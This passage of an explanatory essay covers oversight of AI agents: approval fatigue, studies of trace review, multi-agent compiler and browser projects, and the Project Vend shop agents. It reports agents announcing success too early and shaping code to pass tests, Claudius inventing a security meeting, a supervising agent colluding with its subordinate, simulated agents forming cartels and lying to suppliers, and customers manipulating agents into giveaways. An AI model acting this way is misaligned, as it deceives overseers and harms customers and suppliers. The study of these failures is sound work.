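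The June study also found that people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Nearly all approval requests are about how, so they involve people in decisions they mostly leave to the agent. That may be why so many people turn the requests off. Anthropic's figures suggest that people who do so still control the planning.

Surveys give some support to both readings. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. But developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without a close look, and they showed no sign of using more safeguards to compensate. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69% interrupted or redirected agents as they worked and 40% let them run with little monitoring, so some did both. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver something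 and deciding, "I'm not going to read anything".

### Whether people can find errors by watching

Watching an agent instead of approving each request works only if users can see when it goes wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues tested whether they can in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026). They used Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that displays a trace, a running record of its steps with summaries and screenshots. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

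The participants in the first study had three tasks running at once. One was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common error, which happened six times, was that the agent failed to find the youth price and estimated one. Participants noticed this three times.

In the second study, people judged finished answers with the help of one of three summaries:

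- A flowchart showed the agent's steps in order. With it, participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers.
- A short text linked each claim to a screenshot. With it, they recognised 52%.
- A specification listed what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. With it, they recognised 65%, though they also took the longest.

Each summary came with different tasks, only two of which had wrong answers, so the ranking is tentative. The participants' reasons are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart makes a process look reasonable even when one of its steps went badly, which would explain why the flowchart did worst.

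The third study compared Magentic-UI's ordinary trace with a new display built around the specification. Participants judged 73% of answers correctly with the old display and 77% with the new one, a difference of two judgements out of 48. When they found an error, it took them an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. When they missed an error, they were more confident in their wrong judgement with the new display, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. The study had 12 participants, so all these differences are rough.

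Green check marks may have caused some of the false confidence. The display marked a requirement as met whenever the agent's trace listed it as met, even if it wasn't. The display by Hossain and colleagues avoids this problem by using a separate record of what the agent did.

These participants spent nearly four minutes on each answer, with no other work to do, and were still wrong about a quarter of the time. Watching several agents at once is unlikely to be easier. But Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues mostly tested the review of finished work, and someone following an agent live may notice things that someone reading the trace later would miss.

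### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

Human oversight is a common response to the risks of AI agents, and the EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who answer one approval request after another get tired and stop reading them, and automation bias inclines them to approve anyway. They also no longer do the underlying work, so they lose the skill needed to judge it. Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, because a more capable system gives its operators less practice for the rare moments when they have to step in.

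They add that the models themselves could get worse. Developers often train models on users' reactions. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would further weaken later users' oversight.

Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper and measured none of this themselves, and the evidence they cite is uneven. Reports from people who use agents support approval fatigue well, while the feedback loop through training is a prediction. The evidence for loss of skill comes largely from older forms of automation and other uses of AI, including a study that recorded weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. People who approve agents' actions may plausibly lose skill in a similar way, but this is an inference. Testing it would require measuring how well the same people catch agents' errors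 before and after months of overseeing agents.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns something for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents change faster than people can adjust. This is a fair answer, but people may still adapt, and the rising interruption rate in Claude Code could be an early sign of it.

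Some of their remedies would reduce the number of requests. A coordinator can let an agent act without asking within set limits, or let it finish a whole piece of work and then review all the changes together, much as Danjou does. Other remedies would deliberately slow the coordinator down, for instance by asking for the coordinator's own view before showing the agent's recommendation. They also suggest that employers provide breaks, rotate people between tasks, have them practice regularly without AI, and use reviewers who gain nothing from an approval.

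They also propose planting known errors in agents' work to check whether overseers catch them. This could reveal whether people who auto-approve are really watching, which the usage data don't show. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and employers could use the results to judge staff performance.

The two kinds of remedy depend on each other. With 36 seconds per request, nobody has time to write down an independent view first. If 90 of the 100 requests fell within limits agreed beforehand, or if another model screened them out, the other ten would get six minutes each. That is more time than participants took per answer in the third trace study, but less than in the second. The coordinator would then depend on those limits or that model to select the right ten.

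## Tens to hundreds of agents writing one program

No coordinator can answer approval requests from hundreds of agents. In January 2026, Wilson Lin, an engineer at the AI code editor company Cursor, had a large group of agents write a web browser. Lin reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that the agents made about 10 million tool calls in a week, or nearly 60,000 an hour. If one call in ten had needed approval, as in the earlier example, Lin would have received more than one request every second.

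Lin's agents ran without approvals, as did a smaller team of agents that Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used to write a compiler in early 2026. Lin and Carlini influenced the work almost entirely through the tests and instructions that the agents worked from.

### How sixteen agents shared a compiler

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini reports using 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to write a new C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. The goal was a compiler that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents wrote about 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler can build a working Linux for three families of processor, although for one of them it still relies on an existing compiler for a small part of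 the job.

A short script kept each agent going. Whenever a session ended, the script started another with the same instructions and an empty context window. Carlini used no orchestrator and gave the agents no way to send each other messages. Each session went through the same steps:

1. The agent picks a task and claims it by adding a small text file to a shared folder. The file is a lock, a marker that keeps other agents off the task. One lock, for example, covered the code that reads "if" statements.
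2. The agent works in its own full copy of the code, much as it would in a worktree.
3. When the task is done, the agent fetches whatever the others have finished in the meantime, merges it with its own changes, and sends the result to the shared version.
4. The agent removes the lock.

If two agents try to claim the same task at the same moment, Git rejects the slower agent's lock because its copy lacks the latest version. The slower agent then has to fetch the faster one's lock, and it picks another task. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could resolve them.

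The agents had no memory of earlier sessions, so they relied on notes. Carlini told them to keep progress files up to date, and an agent stuck on a bug often listed the approaches that had failed. Agents usually took the next most obvious problem, but a few had standing jobs, such as removing duplicate code, writing documentation, or criticising the design as an experienced programmer might.

### Sixteen agents on the same bug

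The locks worked well while there were many separate tasks. At first, hundreds of small tests failed, and each agent could take a different one. Once 99% of the tests passed, each agent took a different open-source program, such as a database, and tried to get it to compile.

Having 16 agents no longer helped with the Linux kernel, because it was one giant task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes.

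Carlini's solution used GCC, an established C compiler, as a reference. The kernel consists of many thousands of files, which a compiler translates one at a time. A new test script used GCC to translate most of the files, chosen at random, and the new compiler to translate the rest. If the kernel worked, the new compiler had handled its share correctly. Otherwise, the fault lay somewhere in that share, so the script could give some of those files back to GCC and try again. If each try rules out half of the suspect files, six tries narrow 64 files down to one. The agents were now finding different bugs in different files, so they could work in parallel again.

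Some bugs appeared only when two particular files both went through the new compiler. Carlini had to add another search for such pairs.

This way of dividing the work depends on already having a correct compiler. A team writing a new kind of program would have nothing like GCC to compare it with, so it would need another way to split one large failure into small ones.

### Why shared locks failed at Cursor

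Lin's browser began as a side project with one agent, which lost track of what it was doing and kept announcing success far too early. Lin then tried several agents of equal status with one shared file, where each agent could see what the others were doing, claim a task and report its progress. An agent had to lock the file before changing it.

Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how the locking went wrong. Agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it. Some failed while holding it, and others tried to take a lock they already had or changed the file without one. Even when the locks worked, 20 agents slowed to the output of two or three (one to three in Lin's later account) because they spent most of their time waiting.

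Carlini's locks probably avoided this because each covered a single task. An agent that found a task locked could take another, and a lock that was never released held up only that task. At Cursor, every agent needed the same lock to claim anything, so one agent that failed to release it could hold up all the rest.

Lin next replaced the locks with optimistic concurrency control, a method used in databases. Any agent could read the shared file at any time, but an agent's change failed if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This was simpler and sturdier than locking, but the project went for long periods without progress because, with nobody in charge, the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes.

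### Planners, workers and a judge

Lin's answer was to give the agents different roles:

- **Planners** explore the code and write tasks. A planner can start subplanners for particular areas.
- **Workers** each take one task, finish it and send in the changes. They don't coordinate with other workers.
- **A judge** decides at the end of each cycle whether the work should continue. The next cycle then starts afresh, which limits drift.

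This solved most of the coordination problems, but each cycle had to wait for its slowest worker, and agents heading the wrong way couldn't correct themselves until the next cycle. Lin then tried a single lead agent that planned, assigned, reviewed and merged everything. The agent paused at random, did the work itself, and declared the job finished too early. Lin concluded that it had too many roles.

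The final design kept the planners and workers and dropped the judge. A root planner is responsible for the whole goal and writes no code. Each subplanner is responsible for one part and can divide it further. When a worker finishes a task, it sends a report called a handoff to the planner that requested the work, including any doubts and departures from the task. Planners can respond to each handoff as it arrives, so no agent has to wait for the end of a cycle.

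Lin also removed an "integrator", an agent that checked and merged every change, because hundreds of workers had to queue for it. A human reviewer in that role would have been overwhelmed much sooner. At its peak, the system made about 1,000 commits an hour. In the interview *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), Lin estimated that about 2,000 agents were running at once by then. Each group of about 300 had its own machine and its own part of the browser.

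### What the person did

Carlini put most of the effort into testing, which included finding good test suites, watching for mistakes the agents kept making, and writing tests to catch them. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added automatic checks to keep such changes out of the shared version.

The tests also had to suit agents, which have a small context window and can't tell how much time has passed. The tests printed only a few lines and wrote the details to a file. Each error in the file had the word ERROR and the reason on the same line, so that an agent could search for it. Agents would spend hours running tests, so a fast option ran only 1% or 10% of them. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could notice when it had broken something. Different agents got different samples, so together they covered all the tests.

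Lin controlled the agents mostly through their instructions and roles. Lin used logs of every message and command to find where many agents were failing in the same way, then changed the prompts or the setup before the next run. Lin could not redirect the agents during a run, and told Willison that "the only thing you can do is stop it."

That made vague instructions damaging. When told to implement the official web standards, the agents worked in depth on features that few websites use. They also neglected speed until the instructions mentioned it and timeouts enforced it. Seemingly minor wording choices had large effects. "Generate many tasks" produced only a few, while "Generate 20-100 tasks" led planners to be much more ambitious. The first version of the browser had an architecture that could not grow into a full browser, which Lin blames on the original specification.

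The person also decided when to stop. Carlini's script would have run forever. Carlini tried hard to fix the compiler's remaining faults, but new features and repairs kept breaking things that worked, so Carlini judged that the compiler was near the limit of what the model could do. At Cursor, the judge could end a cycle, but only Lin could decide that the experiment had gone far enough.

### Tests as a stand-in for correctness

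Carlini warned that the tests had to be nearly perfect, or the agents would solve the wrong problem. The finished compiler passed 99% of the tests in most of the suites. Other people then tried it on programs that weren't in the suites.

Csmith and YARPGen generate random C programs to expose miscompilations, in which a compiler accepts a valid program and, without reporting an error, changes how it behaves. YARPGen works out in advance what each program should print, but Csmith can't, so testers compile its programs with two compilers and compare the results. Regehr (2026), whose research group made both tools, cites early results in which the new compiler got 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs wrong.

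One of the bugs was that the compiler could treat "-8u" as an ordinary minus eight. In C, the "u" makes the number unsigned, a type that has no negative values, so on 32 bits the result wraps around to 4,294,967,288. Regehr thinks most of the bugs he found are what one would expect from someone who had not read the C standard carefully.

Chris Lattner, who created the widely used C compiler Clang, studied the code and its history. In *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), he calls the compiler a milestone and compares it to the early work of a strong undergraduate team. But several design choices seem meant to pass the tests rather than handle C in general, and he expects the compiler to do poorly on programs unlike its test suite.

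Regehr's next experiment was more encouraging. He cut each failing program down to a few lines and asked another model, GPT-5.3-Codex, to fix the bug, with GCC and another established compiler for comparison. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 new programs from each tool produced no miscompilation. However closely the design was tied to its original tests, it could evidently still be repaired.

However, this evidence also comes from tests, which cover only the cases they run, whereas a proof checker accepts a result only if the whole argument holds. The two tools generate programs that use only part of the C language. Regehr is sure that more bugs lie outside that part, and did not try to understand the repaired code.

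Carlini acknowledges that the programs the compiler produces run more slowly than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off, and that an expert would have written better code. Carlini is also uneasy because programmers can easily see tests pass and assume the job is done, and may deploy software they have never checked themselves.

### A browser that did not build

Two days after Cursor announced the browser, a developer who writes as embedding-shapes tried to compile the published code and got 34 errors. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reports that none of the last 100 commits the developer tried compiled cleanly either. Cursor's announcement gave no instructions for running the browser and did not identify a version known to work.

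Wilson Lin replied on the forum Hacker News that the system sometimes left the code incomplete but always converged, and he published a newer version that fixed the build. A week after the criticism, Lin showed Willison the browser loading Wikipedia and CNN. It was usable but a little slow. An agent had switched off JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, because other agents were still building that part.

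The broken builds followed from a deliberate choice. When Lin required every commit to be free of errors, one small mistake could halt the whole system, and many agents would try to fix it at once and interfere with each other's changes, as Carlini's agents had done with the kernel. Lin therefore allowed a small, steady rate of errors and trusted other agents to fix them within a few commits. That seems reasonable for work in progress, but Lin later wrote that such a system also needs a clean branch where an agent regularly tidies up a snapshot for release, and the outside testers had no such branch.

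Another dispute was over the claim that agents had built the browser "from scratch". The browser used parts of Servo, an existing browser engine, and an existing library for some page layouts. Lin agreed that agents could have written some of these parts and began removing them, but listed many other parts that the agents had written, including most of the layout and painting code. The agents had chosen the libraries because the instructions didn't specify which ones they could use. The instructions for a later run did, which corrected the problem.

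The code itself has drawn mostly criticism. Gregory Terzian, who helps maintain Servo, called it "a tangle of spaghetti", R&D World reports. In *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026), Software Improvement Group gave it 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, among the worst 5% of the systems the company sees. By its estimate, changes would take about four times as long as in a well-built system. The company sells the tool that produced these scores, but it applies the same scale to ordinary commercial software. Its size figure of over 3 million lines needs more caution, because Lin wrote of over 1 million and R&D World's similar count of 3.16 million includes third-party code and generated documentation.

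Lin described the browser as a way to study how agents work together and never meant it for everyday use. The project doesn't show that a browser of this quality needs hundreds of agents. Embedding-shapes, annoyed by the publicity, directed a single Codex agent for three days and produced a basic browser in 20,000 lines, using only the libraries that the operating systems provide. Willison (2026) tried it and reports in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* that it displayed his blog almost perfectly. Nobody has tested both browsers the same way, and Lin attempted far more. But Lin's agents used trillions of tokens, while the whole compiler took about two billion.

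### What a hierarchy saves and hides

Lin's workers don't talk to each other, largely because of arithmetic. Each of *n* agents could be in contact with *n* − 1 others. Multiplying the two numbers counts every link twice, once from each end, so the number of links is:

n(n − 1) / 2

With 16 agents, there are 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 possible links between pairs. With 200 agents, there are 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900. The team is 12.5 times as large, but it has about 166 times as many links. Frederick Brooks used the same count in *The Mythical Man-Month* in 1975 to explain why adding programmers to a late project can make it later.

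A hierarchy needs far fewer links. If 200 workers report to ten subplanners, twenty to each, and the subplanners report to one root planner, there are 210 links and no agent has more than 21. The agents in Carlini's team exchanged no messages, because each dealt only with the shared code and its folder of locks.

Summarising also loses information. In this example, the root planner gets ten summaries covering 200 handoffs, and the person at the top may read only one summary of those. A worker's doubt about a task reaches the root planner only if the first summary includes it, and reaches the person only if the second does too. A worker also can't ask a worker under another subplanner for something it needs. One of Lin's agents needed a JavaScript engine before the agents building one had finished, so it brought in an existing engine as a stopgap. A human programmer might well have done the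 same, but would probably have told someone that it went against the plan.

A hierarchy also leaves the parts of the program as dependent on each other as before, because it reduces only the number of messages. Lin found that most commits merged without conflict, which suggests that the planners divided the work well, but Git reports a conflict only when two changes overlap in the text. If two workers make incompatible assumptions in different files, as the bus agents could have about how long a bus lasts, both changes merge and the error shows up later, if a test catches it.

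### When a team does better than one agent

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested at Google and MIT whether teams are worth these costs. The 2026 revision covers 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, up from 180 in the first version. The researchers compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, agents work alone and software joins their answers without comparing them.
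- In a centralised team, an orchestrator divides the work and checks the results.
- In a decentralised team, all the agents discuss the task with each other.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and some direct contact between agents.

Every arrangement had the same total budget for a task, so agents in a team each had less to spend. The results depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Success rate of a single agent | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
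|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting plans in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read company filings while another follows the news and another looks at operations, and an orchestrator combines their findings. In the game Minecraft, a single agent could make an object in three steps, each depending on the last: look up the recipe, place the materials and craft the object. The team of agents gave the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although a third agent could see both, and used up its budget on messages.

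The study estimated that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times, compared with a single agent. These figures measure the extra work that coordination failures caused, based on the agents' logs. Measured by failed tasks, the amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. Averaged over the six benchmarks, a single agent succeeded 46.6% of the time, independent teams 37.0% and centralised teams 46.3%. Having an orchestrator check the work therefore made up for nearly all of the loss, but centralised teams still did no better on average than a single agent and needed almost four times as many turns.

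Kim and colleagues also found that using a team of agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45% of a set of tasks. The pattern held in 15 of 16 later comparisons, but the statistical term for it was no longer significant under the stricter checks, so 45% is better treated as a rough guide.

These experiments were far smaller than Lin's or Carlini's. The teams had at most nine agents, the models dated from 2025 or earlier, and the budget averaged 4,800 tokens per trial. Carlini's sessions each produced about 70,000 tokens on average. A team with so few tokens soon uses them up on messages. The finding that teams of more than three or four agents have too few tokens left for reasoning therefore doesn't carry over to a project with a large budget.

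*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) studied agents building web applications and found that average token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight. In larger teams, both the average and the total rose. A coordinator might still pay for the extra tokens to finish sooner.

### Which limits newer models have removed

Newer models have removed some of the limits that Carlini and Lin ran into. Claude Opus 4.5 could write a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. Within a few months, Opus 4.6 could write one that did. Within weeks of that compiler's release, another company's model fixed the miscompilations that Regehr had found. Those faults were different from the ones Opus 4.6 had failed to fix, so Regehr's result doesn't show that the other model could have made the compiled programs fast.

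Long jobs have also become easier for one agent. Lin turned to a team of agents partly because a single agent lost track of the browser and stopped too early. Tests by Lyu and colleagues suggest that newer models are less likely to stop too early.

As solo agents improve, teams may become less useful for tasks that one agent can finish. This would follow from the rough 45% threshold, and it fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that subagents gave no advantage for the same money on randomly drawn tasks. Teams would then make most sense for projects too large for one agent to finish in time.

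A better model would do less to solve the kernel problem. Sixteen agents running a better model would still have run into the same bug if their only test was whether the whole kernel worked. They might have thought of comparing against GCC themselves, which would have saved Carlini some work, but they would still have needed a compiler that someone already trusted.

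## A shop run by a team of agents

Most of a shopkeeper's decisions can't be tested the way a compiler can. A discount may be a mistake or a good way to keep a customer, and it may take weeks to tell which from the accounts. In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates the safety of AI models, began Project Vend to find out whether agents could run a small shop. Their published reports describe how the agents lost sight of the shop's purpose.

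### One shopkeeper

The first shop was a small refrigerator in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. For about a month, an agent running Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers on Slack. Staff nicknamed it Claudius. Its instructions, quoted in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

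Andon Labs employees did the physical work of restocking the fridge for an hourly fee. They also acted as the wholesaler, without telling Claudius. Claudius kept notes on things like its cash flow because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window.

The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes, which an employee had first requested as a joke, for less than it had paid. It also offered Anthropic employees a 25% discount. When one of them pointed out that they made up 99% of its customers, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

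### A chief executive for the shopkeeper

By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of several companies. The machines had made more than $14,000 in sales, but according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from staff.

In December 2025, Anthropic published an account of the second phase, also titled *Project Vend*. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, and the business had expanded to New York and London. In *Reality*, a Latent Space podcast interview, Andon Labs co-founder Axel Backlund explained that a single agent had struggled to switch between about ten Slack conversations. Andon Labs therefore split Claudius into parallel branches, each with the context of one conversation and a little shared memory. A separate agent, Clothius, designed and ordered custom clothing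 and other merchandise.

Claudius also got a manager, a chief executive agent called Seymour Cash. Seymour was meant to press Claudius to perform and to stop it handing out discounts and free goods. Seymour could set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sale at a loss, and Claudius had to report back in a Slack channel for the agents. In one message, Seymour required its approval for every financial decision and ruled out any price with a margin below 50%.

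Discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both meant giving up all the revenue from a sale. Seymour refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many, or roughly 89%. People accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but most of what a coding agent proposes is probably harmless, whereas every one of Claudius's requests was for the kind of leniency Seymour was there to prevent. Anthropic concluded that the business may have started to make money despite its chief executive.

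The two agents also talked to each other when there was no business to discuss. Staff sometimes woke to find that the agents had been exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence" all night, in capital letters and emojis. This used up tokens and filled both context windows with text unrelated to the shop.

### What improved the results

Anthropic counts procedures among the changes that helped most. In the first phase, Claudius tended to answer a request for a new product with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In the second, its instructions required it to check both with its research tools before answering. Prices rose and waits got longer, but the quotes were realistic. Anthropic compares such procedures to institutional memory, which spares employees from repeating old mistakes.

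Better tools helped as well. Claudius got a system for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and payment links that let it collect money before ordering. The inventory system now always showed what each item had cost, which made selling at a loss less likely. Clothius did better than Seymour, which Anthropic attributes partly to a clear division of roles. Stronger prompts eventually stopped most of the late-night talk.

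Weeks with a negative profit margin became rare, but it is hard to say which change was responsible. Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same months, and its employees were getting tired of pressing Claudius for deals. But when new customers, reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, took over a machine, they talked it into giving away its whole stock and it went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

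No checklist covers every case, either. An employee asked Claudius for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and Seymour were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans trading onion futures.

### The project in 2026

Lukas Petersson, Andon Labs' other co-founder, told a conference of AI engineers that the vending machines struggled at first but became workable after about six months (Petersson, 2026, *Vending-Bench*). The machine at Anthropic is still running, and there are others at OpenAI and xAI, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*.

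With newer models, Claudius and Seymour have divided the work more sensibly. Backlund said that Seymour now handles new projects, such as a mystery box, while Claudius handles daily requests. Backlund added that Claudius needs less strict management because it rarely quotes too low a price. The two agents still get in each other's way. Seymour once told Claudius not to buy an item because Seymour would buy it, but Claudius had already started the checkout and didn't read the message until the order had gone through. A lock like those in Carlini's compiler project might have prevented this synchronisation failure.

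Many simultaneous requests can still overwhelm an agent. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes a test in which about 25 *Fortune* journalists asked an Andon Labs agent called Vendo to get supplies for a conference. Vendo received dozens of requests at once and lost track of several orders. It also marked some items as bought when they weren't, then ordered everything the night before the event.

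Andon Labs has moved on to harder businesses. Since the spring, an agent called Luna has run Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco with human employees, and another agent runs a café in Stockholm. NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* reports that Luna started with $100,000 and had $61,186 left after five months.

### How an agent drifts

Nobody withdrew Claudius's instruction to make a profit, but it took up only a few lines at the start of its work, and each day of trading added messages from customers, many of whom wanted something. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents become more prone to pattern-matching deeper into the context window, meaning that they tend to continue whatever the text already contains. An agent that can see twenty friendly concessions in its recent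 history is therefore likely to make another, even if that conflicts with its original instructions.

When the history no longer fits in the context window, the agent has to rely on its notes, which leave out details. Suppose Claudius gives one customer 10% off one order because the delivery was late. If the note reads only "agreed 10% discount", without the customer, the order or the reason, Claudius may treat the discount as general policy in a later session.

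Notes can also record things that never happened. On 1 April 2025, Claudius claimed to be a person and promised to deliver goods wearing a blue blazer. Its notes then described a meeting with Anthropic's security staff, which never took place, where it had supposedly learned that the episode was an April Fool's joke. The invented explanation seems to have helped Claudius return to normal, but an invented supplier price could have misled it for weeks.

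A simple calculation illustrates how small losses add up. Assume that every hand-over, whether from one agent to another or from a full context window to a summary, keeps 95% of the conditions in an instruction, and that nothing restores the lost ones. The share left after *n* hand-overs is then:

0.95ⁿ

After five hand-overs, about 77% of the conditions remain. After twenty, about 36% remain, so an instruction that began with 20 conditions would have about seven left. To keep 90% of the conditions through twenty hand-overs, each hand-over would have to keep about 99.5%.

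The 95% is only an example, and real losses are unlikely to be so uniform. A condition that comes up every day, such as the price of a drink, has a good chance of surviving. One that matters once a year, like many prohibitions, can disappear unnoticed. The assumption that nothing restores the conditions matters even more. If the agent reread the original instruction after every fifth hand-over, the share would never fall below 77%.

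Forgetting is one problem, and another is that customers pull the agent towards other goals. One customer of an Andon Labs machine got the agent to include a trust score and a business score in every message. Andon Labs observed that the agent then seemed to prioritise those scores far above profit. Winning customers' trust is a sensible way to make a profit, but the agent had made it a goal in itself. During a "Happy Hour", it sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the credit. It also agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1.

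A supervising agent ought to correct this, but Seymour ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and, as Anthropic noted, had many of the same blind spots. According to Backlund, Seymour would start out strict, Claudius would reply that a customer was in a difficult situation, and Seymour would allow an exception. After enough of these exchanges, the two held the same view. Petersson hypothesizes that both were still helpful assistants underneath because of their training. As they talked for hours, their contexts filled up with each other's messages instead of news from outside, and the prompt to be a ruthless capitalist had less and less effect.

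If Petersson is right, putting a different model in charge might not have helped much. Andon Labs had used six models by August 2025 and found all its agents "very sycophantic", meaning too eager to please. Models from different companies can share a weakness if their training has the same aim.

### Measuring drift

Project Vend can't show how much of Claudius's behaviour was drift. An agent that gives discounts from its first day hasn't drifted into leniency. Claudius's return to discount codes may have been as much a relapse into its usual habits as a slow change.

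Arike and colleagues dealt with this problem by measuring each agent against a neutral baseline. They tested how far it departed from the goal in its instructions when its surroundings offered a competing goal, and after it had pursued another goal as a means to an end. The second situation resembles that of the shop agent that collected trust scores. The tests covered contexts of more than 100,000 tokens. All the agents tended to drift more when the task required them to adapt over a long time and when something was pushing them away from their goal. A shop full of bargaining customers has both features. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), a later study that builds on the same code, argues in its subtitle that contextual pressure can undermine agents' goals.

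Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulation of the vending business, gives some idea of how newer models differ. It measures whether an agent can keep a business going, which is related to drift but not the same. In an early run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to close the business, and when the daily $2 fee kept leaving its account, it reported this to the FBI as cybercrime. Backlund's main lesson at the time was that models broke down when their context windows were very full. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, which lasts a simulated year and many millions of tokens. Models used to fail partway through, but according to Backlund they now always last the full year.

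Newer models don't always score higher, though. Petersson reported that Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7, and linked this to Anthropic dropping a part of the training that taught business skills. Some newer models also fail in the opposite direction from Claudius. From Opus 4.6 onwards, Andon Labs saw agents in the simulation form price cartels and tell suppliers about cheaper offers that didn't exist. Those agents still pursued profit but had lost, or never had, the unwritten condition that they should do so honestly, and a test that measured only profit would count this as success.

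Real shops give more realistic evidence, but each event happens only once. Petersson proposes copying a working agent with its real history and continuing in simulation, so researchers can repeat the same moment many times. Andon Labs has used this method to compare how several models answer one harmful request, with 25 trials each. Researchers could also use it to measure drift directly, by giving the same request to copies of one agent from its first day and its hundredth.

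### Keeping agents to the original request

A fixed written specification doesn't fade as a conversation grows, but it helps only if the agent reads it at the right moment. At Andon Market, Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it for months, while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training, but took no action under the employee's contract until Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules. Luna was running Opus 4.8 at the time, according to an Andon Labs post quoted by NDTV, so the problem isn't limited to older models.

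Claudius's inventory system worked better because it showed an item's cost whenever Claudius looked the item up, so Claudius didn't have to remember a rule. Turning a condition into a figure on the screen or a step that the software requires is probably safer than writing it in a policy. But many conditions can't be built in this way, and some aren't foreseen at all, as with onions, which no one had thought to write a condition about.

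Fresh contexts clear out the accumulated chatter and the pattern of past concessions. Claudius's separate branches did this for each conversation, and Lin's cycles at Cursor did it for code. But each fresh context requires another hand-over, which can lose information. A new session that starts from the original instruction preserves that instruction best, but has the least information about what the shop has promised its customers. One that starts from the old session's summary may carry over the drift along with the facts.

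Regularly comparing the agent's work with the original request can restore lost conditions, which the hand-over calculation leaves out. Andon Labs found that reminding an agent of its profit goal and asking whether its plans were feasible was effective against exploitative customers. After someone asked whether the Happy Hour made financial sense, the agent worked out that it had taken $40 for goods that would cost about $493,000. It asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled orders.

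It matters who makes the comparison, because an agent that has drifted may judge its actions by the goal it has drifted to. Andon Labs also sends its agents a daily message asking them to reflect on their goals, and they misbehaved anyway. It has other agents watch for misconduct as well, but to save money each sees only a short stretch of messages. That is enough to spot an obviously harmful message, but it is much less suited to slow drift, where every stretch looks reasonable and the problem shows only when a later stretch is compared with the first. To catch slow drift, Andon Labs periodically gives a reasoning model much longer pieces of the history.

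In 2025, people still had to approve purchases, though by 2026 the agents could complete orders on sites such as Amazon themselves. When customers copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each, no order went out because a person had to approve it. A reviewer also stopped an email in which an agent asked MIT to license its algorithms to a vending business. These checkpoints are easier to sustain than a coding agent's constant approval requests because they cover only a few costly or irreversible actions. They limit the damage from drift but don't correct the agent's goal, and the agent may already have promised the goods to a customer before a person reviews the purchase.

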